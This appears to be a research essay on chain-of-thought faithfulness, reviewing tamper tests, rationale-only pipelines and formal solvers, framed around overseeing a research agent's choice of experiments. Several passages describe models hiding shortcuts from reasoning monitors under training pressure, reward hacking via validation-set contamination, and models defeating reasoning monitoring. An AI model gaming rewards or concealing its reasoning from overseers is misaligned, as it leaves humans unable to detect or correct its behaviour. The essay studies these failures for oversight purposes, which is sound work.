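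To test whether the final answer depended on the stated reasoning, the experimenters had the model insert a mistake into one step and regenerate the steps after it, then checked whether the answer changed. To look for unstated influences, they added a line in which the user suggests a wrong answer. The reasoning never mentioned this suggestion, so any fall in accuracy came from an influence the reasoning left out.

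| | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a mistake in the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Fall in accuracy after a wrong suggestion | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Writing the reasoning as questions and answers was enough to triple the effect of a mistake, with almost no loss of accuracy. Only the version with separate calls protected the model from the user's suggestion, which gives some support to Ought's argument about completeness. In a different test of bias, where the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was A, the three methods did about equally well.

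Factored decomposition, which uses separate calls, was 4.2 points less accurate than chain of thought. The model scored 79.7% with worked examples but no reasoning. Chain of thought added 6.3 points to that score, and factored decomposition kept only a third of that gain.

Even with factored decomposition, about two thirds of the answers stayed the same when the reasoning contained a mistake. The method withholds the context from the intermediate steps, but the final call, which chooses the answer, still includes the original question. The model also scored 72.8% with neither examples nor reasoning, so it could often answer correctly without them.

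Some of the lost accuracy probably has little to do with making the reasoning legible. The model sometimes wrote a subquestion that nobody could answer without the context, then repeated it and failed again. Training could plausibly fix this. In *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, a post that accompanied the paper, the researchers said they had very low confidence that the loss would generalise. They suggested that, if it did prove large, such methods could be reserved for high-stakes uses, such as AI systems that do alignment research.

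No direct replication on newer models seems to exist. The problem remains, since *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) found that most of the frontier models it tested write reasoning steps they don't need. Researchers have also taken splitting much further on tasks whose steps they know in advance. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) splits a million-step task this way, but leaves "insights" to future work because they are more open-ended. Choosing which experiment to run is closer to an insight than to one of those steps.

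### The legibility penalty

Another commenter on Lanham's proposal argued that the legibility penalty would make models that reason aloud much less competitive, except in especially legible domains such as mathematical proof and programming. Mathematicians use plenty of knowledge that they can't put into words, but others can check the finished proof without it.

Training could also make the text harder to read. The commenter warned that if developers reward correct conclusions, a model will tend to pack more into each word than people do and to express ideas that people don't normally put into words, such as the many fuzzy correlations it has learned. Penalising unusual language might only keep the text looking like human reasoning.

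One respondent agreed that the performance penalty was the main concern and expected larger end-to-end models to win in the long run. But they hoped that mathematics, programming and other legible work might be enough for AI to transform the economy, given how much people now do remotely. They thought that having to explain itself in words would badly handicap a system controlling a fusion reactor, but that AI's successes weren't coming from physical control.

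Anyone can check whether an AI research agent's code runs and what score it reached, but its choice of experiment is harder to check. An agent with time for one of three experiments never finds out what the other two would have scored, so a good result doesn't justify the choice the way a valid proof justifies the hunch behind it. Average results over hundreds of choices could show that an agent picks well, and people might then trust its picks without reasons, but they still wouldn't know why it made any particular one.

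Jan Kulveit's essay *Limits to Legibility* (2022) uses the game of Go to illustrate the problems with demanding reasons. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players, could support its judgment of a position by showing a few ways the game might continue. These might convince a person, but the program would have chosen them to fit a judgment its neural network had already made. A human grandmaster who had to play only the moves he could best justify would play worse. Kulveit also worries that a strong norm of giving reasons pushes people to invent arguments for conclusions they reached in other ways. A rationale-first design could therefore reduce both performance and the completeness of the stated reasons.

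### When giving reasons makes choices worse

Psychologists have seen a similar penalty in people. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 students' ratings of strawberry jams with those of experts. Some students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while others wrote about their choice of university subject. According to the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the ratings of students who gave reasons barely correlated with the experts' (0.11), compared with 0.55 for the other students. In a second study, 243 students chose courses, and those who analysed their reasons agreed less with expert opinion. Wilson and Schooler suggest that looking for reasons draws attention to poor criteria, which people then use to choose.

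The ratings of the students who gave reasons closely matched what they had written. A rationale-first design aims for this match, but here it came with worse judgments. The study is small, though, and most students tasted all five jams before explaining any, so their memories may have interfered. Five students in an early version explained each jam right after tasting it and agreed better with the experts, but five is too few to conclude much. Expert tasters also have a vocabulary for jam that students lack. A language model may be more like the experts in this respect, because it has read a great deal about machine learning.

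Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, gave models six tasks on which earlier studies had found that people do worse when they think in words. In one, the model sees 15 strings of letters generated by hidden rules and has to judge whether a new string follows the same rules. GPT-4o was right 87.5% of the time when it answered immediately and 64.4% when it reasoned first. Guessing would average 50%. Seven of the eight models tested both ways did worse with reasoning, mostly by much less than GPT-4o.

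In another task, models learned labels for ten vehicles over repeated rounds with feedback. One feature predicted the label for eight of the ten, while the licence plate identified every vehicle. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 rounds to learn all the labels without reasoning and 12.5 with it. When it reasoned, it tended to stay at eight correct labels, probably because it kept applying the general rule. Prompting it to match licence plates removed the disadvantage. The right method was easy to put into words, so the loss in this case came from reasoning about the wrong thing.

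Reasoning mostly helped when models had to choose the best of four apartments from statements about 80 features. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 50% to 62% when the best two apartments were close and from 81% to 95% when the best one stood out. The task comes from research claiming that people make complex choices better when they don't deliberate. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference between models and people to memory, as the models could look back at every statement. The difference may not be that large, however, because The MIT Press Reader describes a later experiment with almost 400 participants that found no advantage in choosing without deliberation.

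Choosing an experiment can resemble either kind of task. Comparing the listed costs and likely gains of eight candidates is much like choosing an apartment. If the agent instead relies on a pattern across 300 earlier training curves, its task is closer to the one with the letter strings. The penalty could then be larger in a rationale-first design than in these tests. The tested models could still see the examples when they answered, but a chooser that sees only the rationale would need the writer to put the pattern into words.

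Newer studies mostly vary how long a model reasons. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy often rises with the length of the reasoning and then falls. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) examines problems on which large models do worse than small ones. Asking for brief answers helped the large models a lot, but asking for an answer with no reasoning lowered accuracy. On the commonsense questions in *BrainBench* (2026), longer thinking helped models work out what a speaker meant but sometimes led them to abandon a correct first answer about physics. A short rationale might therefore reduce performance less than a long one, provided it contains enough information for the chooser to decide.

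*To Think or Not To Think, that is The Question* (2026) found that when models saw the answer options before reasoning about what other people believe or intend, they often worked backwards from the options to justify one of them. They did this less, and performed better, when they had to reason first and match their conclusion to the options afterwards. This is similar to having a writer set its criteria before seeing the candidate experiments.

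*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes failures closer to research work, in an agent that decides which tools to use. In some cases, the agent tried to do a whole calculation in its reasoning and reached a confident wrong answer, while the same agent without explicit thinking ran the code and got it right. In another case, it reasoned that an online document was inaccessible and gave up without searching for it. A research agent could similarly reason its way to a decision against running an easy and useful experiment.

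## Reasoning written first while the full context stays visible

The most common way to get reasons before a choice is ordinary chain of thought, the order-only grade, because it needs no extra software. The model can still see all the code, logs and scores.

Suppose the agent writes out its reasoning before choosing among the three candidate experiments. It writes that lowering the learning rate further would gain little because the last run already lowered it near its end, that a new optimiser would need several runs of tuning, and that the current data has little recent text. It concludes that the next run should add the web text, and then picks that experiment. This doesn't show whether the written reasoning influenced the choice.

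### Tests that tamper with the reasoning

The standard tests change the reasoning, ask for the answer again and see whether it moves.

A researcher can *truncate* the reasoning by cutting it off after the first sentence or removing it entirely. If the agent still picks the web text with no reasoning, it didn't need the four sentences to make that choice. That is a reason to suspect it had already chosen before writing them, but not proof, because the agent may have made the same comparison silently in the run without reasoning.

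One can *insert a mistake*, as Radhakrishnan and colleagues did. Here, one could change the first sentence to say that the last run kept the learning rate constant. If the agent's pick changes, that shows it uses what it has written. An unchanged pick is ambiguous, because the agent may have ignored the sentence, or it may have checked the log, noticed the error and corrected for it, as a good researcher would.

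*Removing one step* shows whether that sentence was necessary. It misses sentences that can substitute for each other, as with the two logs that both show web text helping.

Replacing the whole text with *filler*, such as a row of dots, tests whether the content of the reasoning improves the model's picks. A longer text gives the model more computation before it answers, and it could use that computation for work the words don't record. If its picks were as good after the dots as after real reasoning, the improvement would not come from the content.

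*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports truncation, mistake and filler tests on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems but less than 10% of the time on three of the other sets, and the filler dots never improved accuracy.

### Blocking the reasoning inside the network

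A newer test changes the model's internal activations while leaving the text of its reasoning intact. In *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) run a model on a question with and without a chain of thought. They then repeat the run with the chain of thought, but replace the activations at the reasoning positions with activations from the run without it. If the answer depends on the reasoning, its probability should fall.

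Overwriting any part of a network's state can disturb it, so they do the same at an equal number of random positions outside the reasoning. Let $\Delta_{\text{cot}}$ be the fall in the log-probability of a fixed reference answer after overwriting the reasoning, and $\Delta_{\text{ctrl}}$ the fall after overwriting the random positions, with both set to zero if the probability rises. Their measure of how much influence runs through the reasoning is

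$$\text{CMI} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_{\text{cot}} - \Delta_{\text{ctrl}})}{\Delta_{\text{cot}} + \Delta_{\text{ctrl}}},$$

with a tiny constant to prevent division by zero. They call $1 - \text{CMI}$ the bypass score.

The main experiment has only eight prompts, on a model with half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

| Type of question | CMI of each item |
|---|---|
| Question answering | 0, 0 |
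| Arithmetic | 0.08, 0, 0.13 |
| Logic | 0.37, 0.56, 0 |

The researchers conclude that bypass is the dominant pattern, and that logic problems sometimes escape it. The 0.56 comes from a single logic item, one that they mark as wrong, and another logic item scores zero. (Elsewhere they give 0.375 as the maximum, which doesn't match their own table.)

A score of zero also doesn't show that the reasoning had no effect. Suppose overwriting the reasoning lowers the log-probability of the answer by 2, which makes the answer about seven times less likely, and overwriting random parts of the prompt lowers it by 3. The CMI is then zero, although the reasoning clearly mattered. This may have happened here, since random overwriting strongly affected one logic item and one question-answering item that scored zero. The score is also an average over the network's layers. Two of the three arithmetic items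 reached the maximum of 1.0 at some layers, so their low averages hide layers where the answer did go through the reasoning. The two question-answering items stayed at zero at every layer.

Sathyanarayanan and colleagues also tried telling models that someone would inspect their reasoning. The reasoning grew longer and used more language about strategy and evaluation, partly because the prompt asked for it. In the same settings, models could still bypass the written reasoning almost completely, so an overseer can't judge how much a model depends on its reasoning from how thoughtful the text looks.

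### Removing one sentence at a time

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* covers far more ground, with 16 large models and up to six tasks, from judging film reviews to medical questions. The researchers split each chain of thought into sentences, delete one, show the model the question with what remains, and record whether the answer changes. They call the share of deletions that change the answer *necessity*. In a second test they keep one sentence and delete the rest, and record how often the model returns to its original answer. Some of the results, in percent:

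| Model | Film reviews: answer changed by deleting a sentence | Film reviews: answer recovered from one sentence | Maths: answer changed by deleting a sentence | Maths: answer recovered from one sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 98.2 | 8.8 | 80.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8 | 91.4 | 4.8 | 88.7 |
| Grok-4, reasoning mode | 1.4 | 96.8 | 15.7 | 83.1 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5 | 79.5 | 1.4 | 90.9 |
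| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1 | 60.7 | 28.4 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 39.8 | 44.3 | 91.3 | 5.7 |
| o4-mini | 88.3 | 1.6 | 87.5 | 1.7 |

The researchers attribute the high figures at the bottom to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, in which a model is rewarded for solving practice problems. I would be careful with the o4-mini figures. Guessing whether a film review is positive or negative would recover the original answer half the time, and o4-mini could still see the whole review, yet it recovered the answer in only 1.6% of cases. It seems more likely that many of its replies were empty or unreadable and that the software counted them as changed answers, which would also inflate the necessity figure. An error of this type occurred elsewhere in the study, where Claude Opus's necessity figure for sorting news by topic fell from 73% to 3.5% after the researchers fixed the program that extracts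 the answers.

The low figures have a different weakness. When a review calls a film "very, very slow", GPT-5.4 can classify it as negative without a sentence of reasoning. The second test also leaves the review visible, so a 98% recovery rate mostly shows that GPT-5.4 can classify reviews.

Sentences can also back each other up. If a model has two separate lines of reasoning, each enough for the answer, deleting a sentence from one leaves the other intact and the answer doesn't change. The researchers argue that with $k$ such lines, necessity could be at most $1/k$, so GPT-5.4's 0.1% would imply an absurd 1,000 lines or more. But that bound implies that $k$ is at most 1,000, so it could be two.

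On reviews that the study's researchers wrote with a single cue, deleting a sentence of its reasoning changed Claude Opus's answer 3% of the time. When the cues conflicted, as in "terrible acting but beautiful story", the answer changed 35% of the time. The rate rose from 8% to 28% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 18% to 30% for GPT-OSS-120B. Evidence about which experiment to run usually conflicts, so an agent might depend more on its reasoning for such choices than for easy classifications. Nobody seems to have checked this on real research decisions.

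Telling DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary and what would change without it barely made its answers more dependent on those steps. Necessity rose from 14.1% to 15.4%, although the model wrote more sentences about why its steps mattered.

### How far the two studies agree

Both studies find that answers to easy questions often stay the same when the reasoning is removed, and that how much answers depend on the reasoning varies a lot between tasks. They disagree about arithmetic, where Sathyanarayanan and colleagues found little influence through the reasoning, while six small models in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* changed their answers to maths problems in 55% of deletions on average. The layers at which two arithmetic items reached the maximum may explain part of the difference. The studies also used different questions, and three arithmetic prompts are too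 few to support a firm conclusion.

I take the general pattern seriously but would not rely on any individual percentage. An overseer who wants to know whether a particular agent uses its reasoning has to test that agent on the decisions it makes. The deletion test needs no access to the model's internals and cost the researchers one or two dollars per model and task.

These tests cover only the step from $R$ to $D$, so even a perfect result would not show that $R$ is complete. An agent that chooses the web text because it contains validation documents could pass every test without mentioning those documents.

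Liu and colleagues measured how much a model's answers depend on steps that don't support them, and found more of this hidden dependence when the model was less certain of its answer. This held for both math problems and questions that combine several facts. A choice between two experiments that look about equally good is uncertain, so hidden influences may be most common in the decisions where an overseer most wants to know the reasons.

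### What happens when training acts on the text

All of this assumes that nobody has trained the model to make its reasoning look good. Google reported an accidental case in October 2026, when it released Gemini 4 Argon. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the passage that gives the details, from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and was not part of any production model.

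Over the run, words about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

The 61% fall was in suspicious terms, and the number of shortcuts the model mentioned probably fell much less. If shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the signs of them, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model mentioned went from about 89 to 80, and the number it didn't mention went from about 11 to 46. On this rough estimate, the model still mentioned most of its shortcuts but took about four times as many without mentioning them. Someone who monitored the run by counting suspicious terms would have seen what looked like a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

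In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty was the cause, but the comparison is between two small runs, and the size of the effect could easily differ elsewhere.

To see why training would have this effect, suppose a research agent's reward is the gain in validation score, minus 2 points if the agent mentions exploiting the validation documents. Using the contaminated web text raises the score by 3 points, and changing the learning rate raises it by 2.

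| What the agent does | Score gain | Penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the web text and mentions the validation documents | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Lowers the learning rate | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Picks the web text and doesn't mention them | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The penalty makes open exploitation earn less reward than the honest choice. But exploiting without mentioning the validation documents earns the most reward, and the agent only has to change what it writes to do this. It doesn't have to plan any deception. Some rationales will leave out the documents by chance, and training will make those rationales more frequent because they earn more.

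The same pressure can affect the rationale in any design, even one that hides all the evidence from the chooser, because hiding the evidence controls the step from $R$ to $D$ and the pressure acts on the step from $E$ to $R$. A separate chooser can even create the pressure without an explicit penalty. Suppose the writer's reward is the score of the chosen experiment, and the chooser rightly rejects the web text whenever the rationale mentions validation documents. A writer that mentions them gets the learning-rate change and 2 points, while one that omits them gets 3. The more reliably the chooser rejects such text, the more the writer gains by leaving the documents out of the rationale.

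Developers can apply a weaker form of this pressure without training on the text, for example by building five versions of a writer and keeping the one whose rationales reviewers like best. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on the safety report, thezvi quotes Google's policy of not training directly against the tools that monitor its models' reasoning or using those tools' output as a training signal. He adds that indirect pressure may still be making reasoning harder to monitor.

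Rewarding only the result removes the incentive to please a reader, but it doesn't make the text faithful. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites work by Han, Lee and Do in which reinforcement learning on correct answers alone lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held steady. This seems to conflict with the paper's own claim that reinforcement learning is what makes models use their reasoning.

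Training on the text can also make it more faithful. Siegel and Turpin, in *Beyond the Black Box*, describe experiments by Scale AI in which prompts contained a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and training rewarded agreement with the cue even when it was wrong. Models learned to follow the cue and usually wrote reasoning that justified the answer without mentioning the cue. Models that had first been trained to acknowledge such cues still followed them but almost always said so, even for cues that were absent from that first stage. The trainers knew what was influencing the model because they had put the cue in the prompt. Nobody has that knowledge about why a research agent prefers one dataset over another, so it is unclear how much the method would help there.

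### What an overseer of research choices gets

Writing the reasons first does help an overseer, mostly when the text reveals a problem. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, reports that a frontier model's reasoning commonly stated its intention to subvert a task, and that a second model with a simple prompt was very effective at catching this. If a research agent writes that it wants the web text because that text overlaps with the validation set, the overseer can stop the run before it uses any GPU time, and it matters little whether the stated reason caused the choice.

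A clean rationale is weaker evidence of an honest pick when the agent leaves more of its exploits unmentioned. Suppose 10% of an agent's picks exploit the validation set, and the rationales for honest picks never mention doing so. If the agent fails to mention 11.2% of the exploits, as Google's model did at the start of the run, a pick with a clean rationale has about a 1.2% chance of being an exploit. If it fails to mention 36.4%, the chance is about 3.9%. Reading the rationales still helps in the second case, but the reader misses about three times as many exploits.

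Some evidence suggests that models find it hard to hide their reasoning on purpose. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* (2026) describes a study in which OpenAI and several universities told 13 models to alter their reasoning while solving problems, for instance by avoiding certain words. The models succeeded in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wasn't among the 13, is much better at this, and that nobody knew when the model was released because the test didn't exist yet. According to thezvi, Gemini 4 Argon can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, but it does worse on hard tasks when it tries.

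A model that has learned through training to omit something may not need that skill, and the omission may not hurt its performance. To measure how often this happens, the overseer could add validation documents to some candidate datasets themselves, check how much more often the agent picks those datasets than clean copies, and count how many rationales mention the overlap. They can't get this measurement by reading more rationales.

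## Pipelines in which the answering model sees only the rationale

A model that can still see the logs can ignore its own reasoning about them. Researchers who try to make language software interpretable have long prevented this by withholding the input from the model that answers. In this withheld-evidence arrangement, called a *pipeline*, one model selects or writes a rationale, and a second model, trained separately, answers from the rationale alone. Pipeline experiments use tasks with known right answers, so researchers can measure how much withholding the input reduces accuracy.

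### Rationales cut out of the input

The simplest rationale is a piece of the input. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) introduces a system called FRESH. First, a model learns to classify whole documents, and the system uses it only to score how important each word was. A simple rule then keeps the highest-scoring words, or the highest-scoring unbroken passage, up to a fixed share of the document. Finally, a new classifier trains and runs on these snippets alone. The importance scores don't have to be accurate for the rationale to be faithful, because the final classifier receives only the selected words.

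On film reviews averaging 728 words, the final classifier had a macro F1 score (which counts every class equally and has a maximum of 1) of 0.94 when given 30% of the text and 0.95 when given all of it. On single sentences of about 17 words, keeping only a fifth of the words lowered the score from 0.90 to 0.81. Long reviews are repetitive, so most of the text can be removed with little loss. People judged 84% of the film reviews correctly from a randomly chosen passage, compared with 92% from the passage FRESH selected.

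Jain and colleagues acknowledge that FRESH can't show why it selected a particular snippet. The model that scores the words has already learned to predict the answer, so the selection may just reflect that model's prediction.

### Rationales in the writer's own words

Many questions can't be answered from a quotation alone, because they require knowledge that the input doesn't contain. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested free-text rationales on two tasks. In E-SNLI, the model must decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. CoS-E consists of multiple-choice commonsense questions, with three options in version 1.0 and five in version 1.11. People who knew the right answers wrote the rationales included in both datasets.

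The researchers trained several copies of T5-Base, a model with 220 million parameters. The pipeline's rationale-writing model learned to produce rationales from questions, without access to answer labels. The answering model received the rationale and, on CoS-E, the answer options. In the hamburger example, which comes from CoS-E, "tasty" is a reasonable guess for a model without the question.

| What the answering model sees | E-SNLI | CoS-E v1.0 | CoS-E v1.11 |
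|---|---|---|---|
| Human rationale and question | 98.72% | 90.42% | 80.84% |
| Human rationale only | 97.67% | 84.84% | 68.63% |
| Pipeline writer's rationale only | 89.11% | 53.47% | 45.45% |
| Question only | 90.95% | 69.16% | 61.75% |

Removing the question while keeping the human rationale lowers scores by 1.1, 5.6 and 12.2 points. This loss comes from missing information, and it is probably small on E-SNLI because the annotators were told to write self-contained rationales.

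Replacing the human rationales with the writer's lowers scores by another 8.6, 31.4 and 23.2 points, which is the loss from poor rationales. These figures overstate the problem, because no writer that has to work out the answer itself can match people who already know it. It is more useful to compare the pipeline with a model that answers the question directly, and the pipeline scores 1.8, 15.7 and 16.3 points lower than that model.

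Part of the loss may come from training the answering model on human rationales, which rarely point to a wrong answer, and then testing it on the writer's. A version that also received the question had the same problem. With the writer's rationales, it scored about 12 points lower on CoS-E than a model given no rationale, presumably because it had learned to rely on whatever rationale it received.

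T5-Base is very small by current standards, and nobody seems to have repeated the whole experiment with a frontier model. The closest test on long evidence is in *Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports* (Gupta, Yang and colleagues, 2026). One model marks the sentences in an investigator's report that bear on features listed by experts, such as pills at the scene. A second model, with eight billion parameters, decides whether the death was a suspected overdose.

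| What the second model sees | Llama-3.1 (macro F1) | Qwen3 (macro F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Full report | 0.811 | 0.766 |
| Marked sentences only | 0.778 | 0.765 |
| Both | 0.829 | 0.831 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the sentences alone aren't sufficient, which they take as confirming the earlier finding. Llama's results support that conclusion, but Qwen did as well with only the sentences as with only the report, to within 0.001. Both models did best with the report and the sentences together, so the sentences did leave out something useful, even though Qwen didn't benefit from it when given only the report.

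The separation also makes mistakes easier to trace. In one case, the marked sentences mentioned a cut straw, a loose pill and powder, but the second model gave too much weight to the family's denial of drug use. In another, the first model passed on only misleading sentences, so the second could not answer correctly. An expert who checks the sentences before they reach the second model can correct a poor selection by the first model, but not the second model's misjudgment of the evidence.

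Newer models may also write more informative rationales. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations help other models predict how it will answer altered questions. The gain was about 5 points for strong predictors and 11 to 12 for weaker ones. This is encouraging, but it isn't a test of a model that must choose an answer from the rationale alone.

### Has the writer already decided?

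The model that writes the rationale may have chosen an answer before it starts writing. Critics of these pipelines say it must have, because it needs a conclusion to argue for.

Wiegreffe and colleagues compared the pipeline's rationale writer with a joint model that gives an answer and then a rationale. The answering model scored 62.00% on CoS-E v1.0 and 53.15% on v1.11 when given the joint model's rationales, about 8 points higher on each than when given the pipeline writer's. Producing the answer first seems to help a model write a rationale that points to it. But the joint model was also trained on the right answers, so it may simply have been better at the task.

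Its rationale for the hamburger question was that having fun is the only thing people are trying to do. Any reader could pick the right option from this rationale, but it gives no reason for the choice.

Having a model write its explanation before its prediction may matter less for faithfulness than it seems. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) found that models' explanations were no more faithful when they came before the prediction than after it. One possible reason is that the models could do the tasks without reasoning first.

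A writer that has already decided might also encode its decision in the rationale. Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether this could happen in systems that select words as the rationale. They discarded the words, kept only their positions, and trained another model to guess the system's decision from those positions. On film reviews, where chance is 50%, the guesses were right 69% of the time for a system whose two parts were trained together and 54% of the time for FRESH. On posts sorted into 20 topics, where chance is 5%, the guesses for FRESH were right 11% of the time.

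This doesn't show that the second model uses the pattern. Reviewers may put praise and complaints in different places, which would make the positions match the decisions without any code. But training the two models separately doesn't rule out a code either. FRESH's classifier learns from the extractor's snippets, so it could learn to use the pattern even though the extractor was never trained to produce one.

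Free text gives a writer more room to convey the answer, and masking the obvious words does little to prevent this. *READER* (2026) describes a system that judges whether a person or an AI wrote a text and gives a rationale. A simple classifier could recover the verdict from the rationale almost perfectly, even with the words for "AI" and "human" masked, and it did nearly as well when the verdict was wrong. Either a good argument for the verdict or a hidden code would produce this result.

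Jacovi and Goldberg propose making the decision before selecting the rationale. The model decides from the full text, and a selector then looks for a passage that leads the same model to the same decision. This can't lower accuracy, and it guarantees that the passage supports the decision. A research agent could likewise choose freely, then file a rationale only if a fresh call makes the same choice from the rationale alone. The rationale would be sufficient for the choice, but the choice wouldn't depend on it.

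A pipeline can also keep the rationale first but give the writing model less reason to choose the answer itself. Wiegreffe and colleagues mention a system by Kumar and Talukdar that writes a separate explanation for every possible answer before a second model picks one. With eight candidate experiments, the writing model would produce eight arguments. It could still argue more strongly for the experiment it would have chosen, but a reader could at least compare the arguments.

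Another option is a writer that isn't told which decision its text will inform. Jacovi and Goldberg thought that a selector with no access to the final task could be a genuine summariser, but they knew of no such model in 2020. The sentence-marking model of Gupta and colleagues comes close, because it was trained to find evidence of each feature, not to predict the verdict. It isn't entirely neutral, since the experts chose the features for their connection with overdoses. For the agent with one GPU, an extractor would collect every log line relevant to a fixed checklist before anyone proposes an experiment. If the checklist includes overlap with the validation set, there is no obvious reason for the extractor to skip those lines.

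### A solver in place of the second model

The second model may still misread a rationale or answer from its own assessment of the options. Replacing it with a *deterministic solver*, a program that always gives the same output for the same input, avoids both problems. In *LOGIC-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023), a language model translates a logic problem into formal statements for a solver. If a puzzle has five books on a shelf, with the blue book to the right of the yellow one, each book's position becomes a number from 1 to 5 and the clue becomes blue > yellow. The solver then looks for arrangements that satisfy all the clues.

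The last step is faithful because the solver computes its result only from the formal statements. Pan and colleagues say the reasoning is faithful as long as the translation is correct. With GPT-4, the system beat chain of thought on four of five problem sets, including ordering puzzles like the one with the books, where it scored 87.6% against 75.3%. It scored lower on the fifth, with 83.2% against 98.8%.

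These scores include many answers that never went through the solver. If a translation contains a syntax error, the solver can't run it, and the system falls back on ordinary chain of thought. On law school admission questions, only 32.6% of GPT-4's translations ran. The translations that ran gave the right answer 60% of the time, while chain of thought alone scores about 35%. Combining the two in these proportions gives 43%, which is what the system scored. So about two thirds of its answers on these questions had no guarantee of faithfulness. A research agent that chooses freely whenever its formula lacks a number would also make those choices without that guarantee.

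The share of GPT-4's translations that ran rose to 39.8% when it was given the solver's error messages. But a translation can run and still be wrong. In one puzzle GPT-4 confused "above" with "below", and a solver can't detect that kind of error because it doesn't check the translation against the original puzzle.

In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) studied this problem with GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. The models translated 303 logic problems into Lean, a formal language whose proofs can be checked by a program. In one version, a model wrote the translation and the proof together. In the other, it wrote the translation first, and a second call was told to prove the conclusion without changing the translation. The second call could also see the original problem.

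GPT-5 added an assumption in 107 of 909 two-stage runs, and in more than half of these it assumed the conclusion. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the translation at the second stage, and its errors were in the translation. In one problem, the premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the question is whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics. Proving this requires a rule that connects Tokyo with the last summer Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 noted in its reasoning that giving the premise the same meaning as the conclusion would make the theorem trivial, but then translated it that way.

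Comparing the two stages reveals GPT-5's additions, and software that refused any change to the translation would prevent them. Neither measure would catch DeepSeek-R1's error, because both stages use the same faulty translation. The fixed formula for choosing experiments has the same weakness, since the writer can slightly alter an estimate that the formula uses.

The separation also lowered accuracy. On one of the two problem sets, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 69.9% and DeepSeek-R1's from 86.6% to 76.4%. The second call was to a language model, which could break the rules in a way a solver can't, so these drops may not apply to systems like Logic-LM.

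### Discarding an image before answering

Yamaguchi and Nishida (2026), in *Relational Bottleneck Models*, apply the separation to models that read images as well as text, without any extra training. The model looks at an image and a question and writes up to about five relations, such as "pancake, is on, plate", each with a score for its importance. The system then discards the image. To choose each word of the answer, it runs the model once for each relation and combines the resulting probabilities:

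$$\hat{p}(y_i \mid R, q) \propto \prod_{k=1}^{K} p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, r_k, q)^{\bar{s}_k}.$$

Here $q$ is the question, $r_k$ is one of the $K$ relations in the rationale $R$, $\bar{s}_k$ is its importance score, rescaled so that the $K$ scores add up to 1, and $y_{<i}$ is the answer so far. Because the formula multiplies the probabilities, a word needs reasonable support from all the important relations.

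The table compares direct answers, with the image in view, with answers after the system has discarded it.

| Model | Everyday scenes: direct | Discarded | Text in images: direct | Discarded | University subjects: direct | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 60.7% | 55.0% | 78.3% | 68.8% | 42.0% | 37.8% |
| Gemma3-12B | 44.2% | 17.4% | 76.1% | 60.4% | 38.3% | 44.6% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 61.4% | 48.0% | 78.3% | 69.4% | 47.6% | 38.6% |

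Most of the losses are between 4 and 16 points, but Gemma lost 27 points on everyday scenes and gained 6 on university subjects. But the answers depend much more on the text. When the researchers replaced Qwen's relations with ones from randomly chosen questions, its accuracy on everyday scenes fell from 55.0% to 12.4%. In the same test with ordinary chain of thought and the image still visible, it fell from 52.0% to 26.1%.

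The formula may cause some of the loss, in addition to hiding the image. On a sample of 100 questions, Qwen scored 53% with the formula and 59% when it could read all the relations together, still without the image. The difference is only six questions and may be noise, but a model could plausibly have trouble combining facts it can read only one at a time. Both versions hide the image, so the formula isn't needed to prevent a bypass. Yamaguchi and Nishida keep it because it gives each relation an explicit weight.

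When Gemini 3 Flash, a stronger model, wrote the relations, Qwen scored 59.3% on everyday scenes, close to the 60.7% it scored with the image. This suggests that poor rationales cause most of Qwen's loss, although Gemini may have worked out the answers and written relations that reveal them. InternVL improved by less than a point with Gemini's relations, so better rationales wouldn't recover the loss for every model.

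### Which losses a research agent would inherit

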